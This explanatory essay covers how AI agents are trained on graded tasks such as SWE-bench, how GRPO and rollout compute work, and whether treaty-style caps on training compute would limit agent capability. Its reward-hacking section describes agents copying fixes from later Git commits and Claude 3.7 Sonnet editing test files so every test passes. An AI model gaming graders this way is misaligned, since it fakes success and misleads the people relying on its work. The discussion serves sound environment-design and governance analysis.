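# Training environments and agent data under limits on training compute

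## Agents, training environments and limits on training compute

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train one by performing an enormous number of arithmetic operations on a large body of writing, and several draft treaties would limit that number. Their drafters want to prevent systems that could act beyond human control while keeping useful tools available. Such a limit works only if computation is what makes a model capable. Developers now also give models tasks to practice on, programs that mark their attempts, and records of successful work. If the law limits training computation, can better practice tasks still produce a capable agent?

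An agent here is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and reading the results. For example, an agent fixing a bug might open the faulty file, change a line, run the program and read the error message before trying again, whereas a chatbot that only explains the bug is not acting as an agent.

Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training. In it, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge collection of text, as training gradually adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. All later training is called post-training. It includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate chosen examples, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes its own attempts and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The base model is the trained model that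 a given round of further training starts from.

Developers combine these methods. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the base model of its V3 system using reinforcement learning (RL) alone. R1-Zero reasoned well but wrote badly and mixed languages. For the finished R1, the company therefore alternated RL with fine-tuning, according to a later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Starting from an initial checkpoint, the developers first used RL on reasoning problems. The model then generated many candidate answers, and the developers kept the best and combined them with other material to make about 800,000 examples for fine-tuning. A final round of RL covered requests of every kind.

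### A repair task from start to finish

Software repair shows most clearly what practice for an agent consists of, because programmers had been writing tests that can grade the work for years before anyone thought of training models on them. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase, from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. It kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. It then ran those tests before and after each human fix, and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, each with tests that can check whether a new attempt fixes the same bug.

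One of them concerns Requests, a Python library for fetching data from the web. A user had reported that when a program supplied the request type GET as raw bytes, the library converted it to the text b'GET', including the quotation marks, and the server returned "404 Not Found".

The environment is the setting in which the agent acts. Here it is a copy of the library from before the fix, installed with everything it needs to run, typically inside a container that isolates it from the rest of the machine. The task is an instruction inside that environment together with a grader, the program that scores whether the agent did the job. Here the instruction is the user's report, and the grader is the set of tests, which the agent does not receive.

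*SWE-agent* (2024) reports how GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model long since surpassed, performed on this task. SWE-agent is a set of tools that connects a model to a command line, with extra commands for searching and editing files and a viewer that displays 100 lines at a time. On each turn the model writes a short note of its reasoning and a single command, and the environment returns the output.

The model found two copies of sessions.py and picked the right one. It searched for the function that did the faulty conversion and found the call on line 428. It edited the code so that the library would decode bytes into ordinary text before converting them. It then wrote and ran a small script that sent a request in the format that had caused the problem, and got the reply "200 OK". It deleted the script and submitted its changes.

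A complete attempt is called a rollout. Its trajectory is the full record of the reasoning, commands and outputs, and the patch is the final product, a list of lines to add and remove.

To score the patch, the grader applies it to the original code and runs two groups of tests, which the survey *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026) defines formally. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and must succeed on the patched code, which confirms the repair. Pass-to-pass tests must succeed on both, which confirms that the repair broke nothing else. An average SWE-bench task has about 121 tests, nine of them fail-to-pass. The patch scores 1 if every test succeeds and 0 otherwise. GPT-4 Turbo's patch scored 1, although the human programmer had solved the problem differently, using a helper function from elsewhere in the library. If a model attempts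 the same task many times, the share of rollouts that succeed is its pass rate.

These tasks exercise an agent and not just a writer of code, because the codebases are so large that most of the difficulty lies in finding the lines to change. According to Jimenez and colleagues, the average report is 195 words long, and the average codebase has 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, of which the human fix changes about 33.

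A test suite measures only what its tests cover, however, so the quality of the practice material matters. In a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain report on interviews with 18 people at AI laboratories and at the companies that build environments for them. The interviewees ranked robustness against reward hacking as the most important quality of a good environment. Reward hacking means earning a high score from the grader without doing the intended task. For instance, in a carelessly prepared repository, the agent can look up a later version of the code and copy the fix. One interviewee added that many patches can pass the same tests even though some are much better engineered than others.

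Environments exist for many kinds of work besides programming. Barber and Denain describe a copy of a holiday-rental site in which the agent must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and a spreadsheet program in which it must build a table of revenue by region. One spreadsheet environment may support hundreds of tasks, while a programming environment more often has just one. People in the field use the terms loosely and disagree about where an environment ends and a task begins.

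SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks are for evaluating models, and training on them would make the evaluation unreliable. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents a separate set of 2,438 training tasks. Each has a codebase, the software to run it, tests and a written instruction.

### Imitating a rollout and scoring a group of them

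The Requests run was an evaluation, so it did not change GPT-4 Turbo's parameters. A developer could learn from such a run in two ways.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a trajectory. At each point, the developer adjusts the parameters so that the next token of the recorded reasoning or command becomes more probable. Developers usually leave tool outputs out of this target, since the agent reads them rather than writing them. The trajectories often come from a stronger model, the teacher, but a frontier model has no stronger teacher to copy. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, trained a coding agent with 32 billion parameters entirely this way. They say the method's main limit is that the teacher's ability largely bounds the student's, though the student may slightly exceed it.

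In reinforcement learning, the model produces the rollouts itself, and the developer needs to know which of them to encourage. The raw score is not enough to decide this, because the model learns little from a 1 on an easy task but a great deal from a 1 on a task it nearly always fails. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains an additional model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt should go. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs less compute because it does without the additional model. GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average.

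Suppose the model makes G attempts and the grader gives them the scores r₁ to r_G. Each attempt then receives an advantage, which is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of every token the model wrote in an attempt with a positive advantage, and lowers it for every token in an attempt with a negative advantage. To keep these changes small, the training objective stops rewarding a shift in a token's probability once it passes a set ratio, and penalises the model for drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

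If two of eight attempts at the Requests bug succeed, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65, because training reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rarer. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the compute used for the eight rollouts.

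This last property determines which tasks are worth having. If a model passes a task 2% of the time, a group of four attempts has about an 8% chance of containing at least one success, and a group of 64 has about a 73% chance. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each mathematics question, while *SWE-World* (2026), which trains coding agents with models that simulate the test results, uses four rollouts for each of 32 problems per update. The arithmetic is consistent with Barber and Denain's interviews, in which several people wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One interviewee would discard a task once the pass rate reached around 70%. Tasks with a zero pass rate can become useful after the model has improved on easier ones.

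An environment's value as training material depends on the model being trained. A base model too weak ever to succeed at the tasks gains nothing from RL on them, however good the tasks are. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training on one or a few chips, reports such a case. When a 14-billion-parameter model was trained to repair bugs in full repositories, training became stable but the model was still not learning, and Verma turned to learning from a teacher instead. This is one person's experience on a small budget, but Shen and colleagues give the same warning in general terms.

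*DeepSeekMath* describes both uses of a rollout, SFT and RL, as the same operation. For each token, they take the direction that would make it more probable and multiply it by a coefficient. In SFT, the coefficient is always 1 and the text comes from a chosen collection. In GRPO, the current model generates the text, and the coefficient depends mainly on the advantage, so it can be negative. SFT can therefore work from a single good trajectory, while RL needs several attempts that differ in score and a grader good enough to tell them apart.

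A middle option is to train a model to imitate its own successful attempts. *DeepSeekMath* tested two versions of this on a small 1.3-billion-parameter model. Early in training, imitating successes from the initial model worked about as well as imitating fresh ones from the model as it trained, but later the fresh ones were clearly better. DeepSeek used a form of this method when it selected candidates for R1's 800,000 examples, and laboratories also use it when they recycle successful RL trajectories as examples for later models.

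### How to count training compute

Regulators and researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. The count is the total for a training run and does not measure speed.

When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Generating or reading text therefore takes about 2 × parameters × tokens operations. Training also has to work backwards through the network to find out how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations in total.

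For a model of 32 billion parameters that trains on 36 trillion tokens, the sum is

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

Many current models are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many parallel blocks of parameters and send each token through only a few of them. Parameters not used for a token require no operations, so for these models the formula counts only the active parameters. A model with 200 billion parameters that uses 20 billion for each token takes about as much compute per training token as an ordinary model with 20 billion parameters.

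The same rule can be used to estimate the compute for a rollout. Shen and colleagues note that a coding agent's trajectory often runs to 32,000 tokens or more. For a model with 32 billion parameters, generating a 32,000-token trajectory takes about 2 × 10^15 FLOP and training on it takes about 6 × 10^15, for a total of about 8 × 10^15. This is a low estimate because it assumes that the software stores intermediate results instead of reprocessing the whole history at every step. It also leaves out the compute for attention, which relates each token to all the earlier ones and grows with the length of the text.

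### Caps, thresholds and three budgets

A compute cap forbids training above a stated number of FLOP, while a compute threshold allows it but attaches duties such as reporting or evaluation. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) includes both, with a ban above 10^24 FLOP and regulation from 10^21 up to that level. Drafters tend to call both numbers thresholds, so readers have to check whether a rule bans training above the number or only regulates it.

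Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Drafters who want to stop more general systems but permit tools and narrow systems, such as software for self-driving cars, therefore use training compute as a proxy for capability, because they can define and measure it. They also expect inspectors to be able to enforce a compute limit, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips whose production and location governments could track.

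The three illustrative budgets below come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). This draft agreement was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that campaigns to halt the development of AI systems far beyond human ability. No government has adopted it, and its drafters call their numbers best guesses. They also calculated how long 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take to reach the lowest and highest budgets. The middle entry in the last column is scaled proportionally from their results.

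| Budget | What the draft does with it | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Bans any training run above it | about 2 years |
| 10^23 FLOP | Bans post-training of an existing model above it | about 73 days |
| 10^22 FLOP | Requires approval and monitoring of runs above it | about 7 days |

The first two are caps and the third is a threshold. The model in the worked example would take 7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, seven times the top budget. Its developer could comply by training on about 5 trillion tokens instead of 36 trillion, or by keeping all 36 trillion and shrinking the model to fewer than 5 billion parameters. Training DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues put at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would also have been illegal.

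It would still be legal to own, however. The drafters counted between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025, and the developers of many had published the parameters for anyone to run and retrain. The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP exists for these models. At 8 × 10^15 FLOP per rollout, it would allow a model of 32 billion parameters about 12 million rollouts, or 190,000 groups of 64. A developer who wanted to stay below the monitored level could run a tenth as many.

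## The case that environments and data now limit agents more than compute does

The 10^23 limit allows 190,000 groups of rollouts, and how much a model learned from them would depend on the tasks. Many people in the industry now see the supply of good tasks as a main constraint on progress. Barber and Denain call creating tasks and environments "a key bottleneck for scaling capabilities", because a laboratory that adds compute to RL without varied, well-made tasks risks wasting much of it.

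Such tasks are scarce, Kourabi and Patel (2026) explain in the SemiAnalysis report *RL Environments and RL for Science*, because developers must build most of them from scratch. Pre-training could draw on the whole internet, but nobody has yet assembled a comparable collection for RL. Kevin Lu, whom Barber and Denain cite, has also argued that scaling up environments is one of the key challenges for continued progress. Even where raw material is plentiful, most of it is unusable. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated pipeline that started with 450,000 GitHub pull requests and kept only 21,336 tasks, less than 5%, after checks much like those used to build SWE-bench.

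### Getting more from compute, or needing less of it

People who hold this view often conflate two claims. One is that better environments increase the capability gained from each FLOP. The other is that better environments can replace compute, so that a developer with little compute and excellent tasks could match a rival with far more compute and ordinary tasks.

Most of the evidence concerns how much capability each FLOP yields. OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, wrote that RL on automatically gradable tasks produced so much capability per dollar that laboratories gave it compute meant for pre-training. Models stayed about the same size that year, while RL runs became much longer.

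Kourabi and Patel's main example is similar. By their account, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. If they are right, this is strong evidence against judging a model by its pre-training. But they attribute the improvement to growing RL compute, and tasks matter in their account because RL on that scale needs a steady supply of them. They add that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained a good deal from larger pre-training runs over the same period.

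*Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's report on its own agent system, comes closer to claiming that environments can substitute for compute. It treats executable environments as something to scale up alongside parameters, data and the compute used to run a model, and it claims that its system performs among the leading ones with a substantially smaller model than many of them use. The developer ran these evaluations itself. The full system also runs several agents in parallel, which takes extra compute during use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the environments contributed. Experiments such as LIMI, which fine-tuned an existing model on a very small set of chosen examples, test the idea more directly.

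### Choosing tasks by pass rate

For RL, part of the gain per FLOP is easy to calculate. If a model passes a task with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the share of groups of G attempts that are useful to it, because they contain both a success and a failure, is

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

*Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (Zhang, 2026) gives a second measure, the variance of the score. A score that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), which is greatest when the model passes half the time. The table gives both measures for groups of 64.

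| Pass rate | Groups with both successes and failures | Variance, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 73% | 8% |
| 50% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| 70% | nearly 100% | 84% |
| 99% | 47% | 4% |

If a developer spent the whole 10^23 FLOP on tasks that the model passes 0.1% of the time, about 12,000 of the 190,000 groups would contain anything to learn from. With tasks that the model passes 2% of the time, about 138,000 would, nearly twelve times as many for the same compute.

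This is why developers measure the pass rate before they train on a task. In Endless Terminals, a pipeline Zhang describes, a frontier model attempts each new task 16 times, and the developers keep the task only if at least one attempt succeeds. This step removes about half of the tasks that passed earlier checks. Sellers select tasks similarly. Scale's catalogue of ready-made training material, *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*, advertises tasks picked from cases where the best models still fail. General difficulty ratings are a poor substitute for these measurements. Zhang reports that in another project, SWE-smith, such ratings predicted whether a model could solve a task but not how much the task helped in training.

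The variance formula favours tasks with a 50% pass rate and gives little reason to retire a task at 70%, as one of Barber and Denain's interviewees would. A likely reason for retiring it is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a success on a task with a 70% pass rate gets an advantage of only about +0.65, compared with about +7 at 2%. The model also has at most 30 percentage points left to gain on the easier task, so the same rollouts are probably more useful on a harder one. Developers have to choose tasks again as the model improves, and one interviewee wanted a mixture of tasks at 0%, 5% and 30% so that new ones would keep coming within reach.

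Good tasks can therefore partly replace compute. A developer who moves from tasks with a 0.1% success rate to tasks with a 2% success rate could get the same number of useful groups from about a twelfth of the FLOP. The saving is limited because 73% of groups are already useful at 2%, so even perfect selection could raise the number by a factor of only 1.4. After that, the developer needs more rollouts or tasks that teach something more valuable. Adding more environments of the same general kind also has diminishing returns. In Agent-World, another system that Zhang reviews, the average score across four areas roughly doubled as the number of environments rose from zero to a few hundred, and then levelled off.

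Selecting training data also takes compute. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier SemiAnalysis report (Patel and Kourabi, 2025), examines a stage of RL in which Alibaba trained its Qwen model on fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs. Each pair had to be new to that stage and as hard as the model could handle, and together the pairs had to cover many subjects. Finding such pairs takes extensive filtering and many trial runs of a model. Patel and Kourabi conclude that RL uses data efficiently and compute inefficiently. They still call data "the moat", the advantage that is hardest for competitors to copy.

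### Graders and reward hacking

A task at the right pass rate can still do harm if its grader is wrong. One interviewee told Barber and Denain that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved". In reward hacking, an agent earns high reward without solving the task, for example by copying the fix from a later version of the code.

The agent can get to the later version because programmers usually keep a project in Git, which stores every saved change, or commit, along with the current files. A careless builder restores the files to their state before the fix but leaves the later commits in the history, where the agent can list them.

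Suppose 63 of 64 attempts try to repair the bug and fail, while one copies the fix from a later commit. The copied answer gets an advantage of about +7.9, the largest possible in a group of that size, so training makes the model more likely to look through the history. Choosing tasks by pass rate would not catch this, because the task's apparent pass rate of 1.6% meets the interviewees' minimum of one success in 64. The builder has to delete the later commits and then look for other shortcuts, which one founder said takes "many many iterations".

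Agents find other shortcuts too. Patel and Kourabi report that an outside evaluator caught Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet editing the test file so that every test passed. They write that Anthropic greatly reduced such behaviour in Claude 4 by improving its environments, making the reward signals clearer and monitoring for cheating. This is good evidence that reward hacking comes partly from faults in the training material, which better material can correct. Barber and Denain also found that models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year.

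The most reliable graders check a result by running something, such as a test suite or a comparison between a database and its correct final state. Nobody can write such a check for the quality of a research summary, so developers ask another model to judge the work against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Those judges are easier to fool. Zhang cites a project, R2E-Gym, in which a grader that read attempts without running the code responded more to the agent's style of reasoning than to the patch. Zhang sees a general trade-off in which tasks that are easier to write tend to be harder to score. If that is right, good environments will be slowest to arrive for work with no clear right answer.

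### What laboratories pay

Laboratories pay high prices for material that meets these standards.

| Purchase | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Several interviewees of Barber and Denain |
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Close copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee |
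| Contract with an environment company | $300,000 to $500,000, or often $1 million or more per quarter | A researcher at a newer laboratory; a founder |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the non-exclusive price | Two founders |

Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to train an agent that uses a browser. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost $6 million, but a buyer pays once and can reuse them to train later models. Buying a cheap task may cost more than it saves, since Mechanize, which builds environments, estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during RL.

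The largest figure comes from the technology news outlet The Information. According to Barber and Denain, it reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, about twenty times the 24,667 coding tasks that DeepSeek used for its V3.2 model. The report does not establish how much Anthropic actually spent.

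The Information later reported that Fleet, a two-year-old environment company, was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $750 million, and that its annualized revenue had grown from $1 million late in the previous year to more than $60 million. The valuation and revenue figures come from one unnamed person, and the $60 million is the latest quarter's revenue, about $15 million, multiplied by four. In July 2026, Dina (2026) reported in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had invested in Bespoke Labs, another environment company.

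Much of the evidence about this spending comes from sellers, who gain when laboratories and investors believe that environments are the bottleneck. The price of a task is better supported than most of the figures, because a researcher at a newer laboratory confirmed the range that founders gave. High prices and fast growth show that laboratories want environments, but not how much more capable the resulting agents are. Laboratories also still spend far more on compute. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026, 19 times the sum that Anthropic reportedly discussed.

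An input that makes up little of the spending can still limit the whole process if money cannot quickly buy more of it, and this is the interviewees' best argument. Several said that the hard part is quality control. Companies can find experts to write tasks, but they struggle to find people who can manage those experts, keep them motivated and make sure they are not handing the work to a language model. One founder said that the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality was the only thing limiting the company's revenue. This is again a seller's testimony, but a seller is unlikely to invent a limit on what it can deliver.

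### What a cap on FLOP would leave free

A compute cap does not limit the quality of the tasks a developer trains on. Under the limit of 10^23 operations on post-training that Scher and colleagues propose, a developer could spend years improving tasks and making graders stricter, then train a better agent within the same limit. People do much of this work by writing instructions, solving tasks by hand and looking for loopholes. The environments mostly run on ordinary servers, as Patel and Kourabi note, and not on the specialised chips that inspectors would track.

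This argument requires only that better environments produce more capable agents per FLOP, not that a small developer with excellent tasks could match a much larger one. If good tasks make every operation more useful, a developer with a thousand times as much compute may gain even more from the same tasks, and a cap would then hold developers further below what they could otherwise achieve. But the drafters of a cap want to keep AI systems below a dangerous level of ability, however large that gap is. As tasks improve, the same number of FLOP will produce more capable agents, so governments might have to lower a cap that was low enough when they adopted it.

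## The case that compute still sets the limit

Developers improved their environments while they multiplied their compute, so agents' progress over that period cannot by itself show which change made them better. People who doubt that environments are now decisive argue that better environments have only kept progress on its usual trend, and that the most capable models still come from the developers with the most compute.

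### Better environments as part of the trend

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, rejects the prediction that agents will improve much faster than before once companies have good RL environments. He kept hearing this prediction in 2025 from people who said companies had scaled up RL on poor environments because good ones were hard to get quickly.

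Companies were already acquiring better environments in late 2024 and 2025, and he expects that this drove a substantial part of the progress in those years. The trend that forecasters extrapolate therefore already includes the effect of improving environments. If environments keep improving as they have, progress will continue on trend. For progress to exceed the trend, environments would have to improve faster than before or start to matter more.

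Greenblatt thinks the same is true of most advances in AI. Each feels decisive to the people working on it, but a steady trend is the sum of many such advances and would slow without them. On this view, a promising new idea is no reason to expect progress to speed up. He counts perhaps two real breaks in the trend in about 20 years: deep learning at scale, which began with the image-recognition network AlexNet, and possibly the scaling up of pre-training, which began with GPT-1. A commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out that both breaks came from hardware. AlexNet moved neural networks onto graphics chips, and later developers had the money to link thousands of those chips together. Neither break came from better data, although two cases are too few to prove much.

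Greenblatt's argument is narrower than the claim that compute sets the limit. He expects better environments to supply a substantial part of progress over the following year or two, though probably not the largest part. He is predicting the pace of progress while every input grows, and a cap would stop training compute from growing. He extrapolates from years when training compute grew about fourfold annually, so we can't use that trend to estimate how much progress would remain if compute stood still. His reasoning gives good reason to doubt a sudden jump, but it doesn't address the worry that agents would slowly become more capable under a fixed cap.

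Greenblatt wrote that he could be wrong if companies have so far captured little of the value of good environments, and if good environments are a much better use of money than whatever else the companies would fund. He saw no public evidence for this and assumed that money moved into environments would come from projects nearly as useful. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the post, gave a reason to take the possibility seriously. He argued that Anthropic needed about a year and a half to catch up with OpenAI's early chatbots, so companies might need about two years to learn to do RL well, and the gains would then arrive in 2026 or 2027.

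Models might also start building good environments for themselves, which Greenblatt expects to happen gradually. He guesses that engineers need a few days to make a new class of environments, so a model would have to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person at least 24 hours. He put that about three years away.

Other readers doubted Greenblatt's method. One noted that the trend he relies on is noisy and covers only about two years. Another compared his reasoning to the theory that market prices already reflect all available information, and doubted that such reasoning applies to companies short of people and chances to test ideas.

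### How the forecast has fared

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt later raised his probability that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He had expected progress to be a bit slower in 2026 than in 2025, but now expected it to be clearly faster.

His reasons give only limited support to either side. New models had twice exceeded his expectations, and models had completed software projects that would take people months or years. He had also come to expect more from better scaffolding, the software that organises a model's work. He expected a large increase in training compute in 2026, probably mostly for pre-training, and large returns from it. He does not list better environments among his main reasons, although he did become more confident in RL.

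He also reports that models' judgment is poor in many fields and improves much more slowly than their general ability as agents. One explanation he considers is that judgment comes mainly from pre-training, or from RL in the same field. If that is right, practice tasks produce strong agents where graders are cheap and reliable, and elsewhere developers still depend on large pre-training runs. This is probably the best current argument for the importance of compute, though Greenblatt offers it only as "one story".

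Other measurements are harder to explain if compute sets the limit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which are trained with RL to work through a problem before answering. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, this horizon doubled about every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025 instead of every seven, while compute costs grew no faster than before. After two years, the faster rate produces horizons about ten times longer than the slower rate would.

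So something other than the growth of total compute sped up progress. Kourabi and Patel credit growing RL compute, which a company can increase by moving chips from other work. The philosopher Toby Ord mainly credits the extra compute that models use while answering. The trend lines can't separate the effects of these causes from the effect of better tasks.

### Compute as a first filter

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), who want governments to regulate AI through compute, report in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the compute used to train notable systems doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. The computation a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more, so the growth came mainly from developers spending more on larger clusters of chips. They spent more because larger training runs reliably produced better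 models. The most general and capable models tended to be those trained with the most compute, and the first groups to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3 had either a lot of compute or grants from organisations that did.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains why training compute and risk go together. More compute lowers a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, along fairly regular curves called scaling laws. Lower loss tends to bring more capability, which tends to bring more risk. Each link is imperfect, so the paper calls compute a very crude proxy for risk. But a regulator can calculate compute before training starts and check it without seeing the developer's code or data. A developer who keeps the same methods also can't reduce compute without getting a weaker model.

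Better environments weaken that last point because the developer's methods change. Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms gradually reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts better data as part of the same process. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates from 2023 that improvements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If training compute grows fourfold a year, that equals 1.2 to 2.2 years of growth. Under the proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP, a model could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. These estimates predate large-scale RL on agent tasks, so the range may now be too low.

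Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as an "initial filter". A regulator would use it to pick out models that deserve attention, then test those models before deciding what the developer must do. Two years later, Ansari (2026) reviewed the literature in *Beyond Training* and reached much the same view, that training-compute thresholds remain useful for screening but are not enough by themselves.

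The case for using training compute as a filter is convincing, but it supports a testing threshold better than a cap. A filter only has to find most of the models worth testing, and the tests can correct its mistakes. A cap makes the FLOP count the final decision, which gives every developer who wants a stronger model a reason to look for ways to build one without exceeding the cap. The historical correlation between compute and capability is little help in predicting how far they would get, because the companies with the most chips could also hire the best researchers and buy the best data, so their success can't be attributed to compute alone.

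### What the spending figures show

Companies appear to spend far more on compute than on environments. Greenblatt estimated that RL on a single hard software task takes 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each, or $10 to $1,000 in total. He thought a company could reasonably spend a similar amount on the environment.

Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 per task is higher because it assumes longer rollouts at full retail prices. A rollout of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million costs $7.50, and five groups of 64 rollouts bring the total to $2,400. Greenblatt replied that many training tasks are smaller and that retail prices may be three times what a company pays for compute. A reader on Redwood Research's blog thought Greenblatt's own figure was 10 to 100 times too low, because a training run might include 10,000 rollouts. The reader seems to have confused the cost of a run with the cost of a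 task, since a run usually spreads its rollouts over many tasks.

Greenblatt expected the industry as a whole to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on RL compute. He reasoned that companies can buy more compute through an established industry, but can't quickly get good environments by spending much more on them.

The reported figures roughly fit this. But Barber and Denain compare $19 billion for compute at OpenAI with $1 billion for environments at Anthropic, a much smaller company. Greenblatt thought OpenAI might spend about $30 billion on everything in 2025 and Anthropic about $6 billion. If Anthropic spent $6 billion, $1 billion for environments would be a sixth of its total.

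Figures for OpenAI alone make a fairer comparison. According to the news site ForkLog, the company planned to spend about $1 billion on human experts and RL environments in 2025, rising to $8 billion by 2030. Barber and Denain say the $19 billion is roughly double the 2025 figure for compute, so that figure was about $9.5 billion. The ratio of compute spending to spending on experts and environments is therefore about 9.5 to 1, close to Greenblatt's estimate. However, both sums are broader than the ones he compared, because experts do more than build environments and the research compute budget covers more than RL.

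All these numbers are uncertain. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that OpenAI raised its expected cash loss for 2026 from $17 billion to $25 billion within about half a year, so the compute projection may be out of date. A different $19 billion, in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), is OpenAI's entire research and development expense for 2025, not a compute figure.

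Even exact figures would not show which input brings the higher return at the margin, meaning the gain from the next dollar. Suppose that a model's capability is proportional to

$$C^a E^b$$

where C is spending on compute, E is spending on environments, and a and b measure how strongly capability responds to each. The next dollar spent on environments then brings

$$\frac{b}{a}\cdot\frac{C}{E}$$

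times the gain of the next dollar spent on compute. If C is 19 times E and capability responds a tenth as strongly to environments as to compute, the dollar for environments brings 1.9 times as much. If it responds a fiftieth as strongly, that dollar brings only 0.38 times as much. The same split of spending fits both cases.

Those who think compute still sets the limit can fairly reply that a company able to buy any amount of compute or environments would move money between them until another dollar spent on either brought the same gain. A 19 to 1 split in favor of compute would then mean that b is a nineteenth of a, and doubling the spending on environments would help only as much as 3.7% more compute. If so, developers under a compute cap could gain little by spending more on environments.

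But companies can't buy as many good environments as they want, so low spending may reflect scarcity rather than low value. Spending also doesn't measure improvements in quality. Greenblatt thinks most of the improvement in environments might come from better knowledge of how to build them, rather than from larger budgets.

### Questions that would settle the dispute

Both sides agree that agents need compute and good tasks, but they disagree about how much one can make up for a lack of the other. Evidence on seven questions could narrow that disagreement.

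1. How much do small datasets add? A few hundred well-chosen examples take almost no compute to train on. If they turn an ordinary model into a strong agent, a cap on post-training will hardly matter. If they work only on models that already had expensive pre-training, compute did most of the work earlier.
2. How far can small models get? Researchers can train models of different sizes on the same tasks and see whether the small ones catch up or stop improving early.
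3. Does skill transfer to tasks that the agent never practised? If it does not, developers need new environments for every kind of work, and broad ability has to come from pre-training.
4. Where does the quality of training data come from? People may supply it by writing and checking tasks. A larger model may also supply it by generating solutions and filtering them, in which case good data is partly the product of compute that someone spent before.
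5. What do long tasks cost? If agents need many more tokens and attempts to learn work that takes days, a cap could limit long-horizon agents even when their developers have excellent tasks.
6. Who can obtain the inputs? A small developer gains little from a cap that ignores environments if only the largest companies can afford good ones.
7. What can rules reach? Sastry and colleagues rate compute as easy to detect and data as hard to detect. Governments might therefore keep counting FLOP even if tasks turned out to matter more, unless inspectors could find some way to track the tasks.

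## What a few hundred or a thousand chosen examples can do

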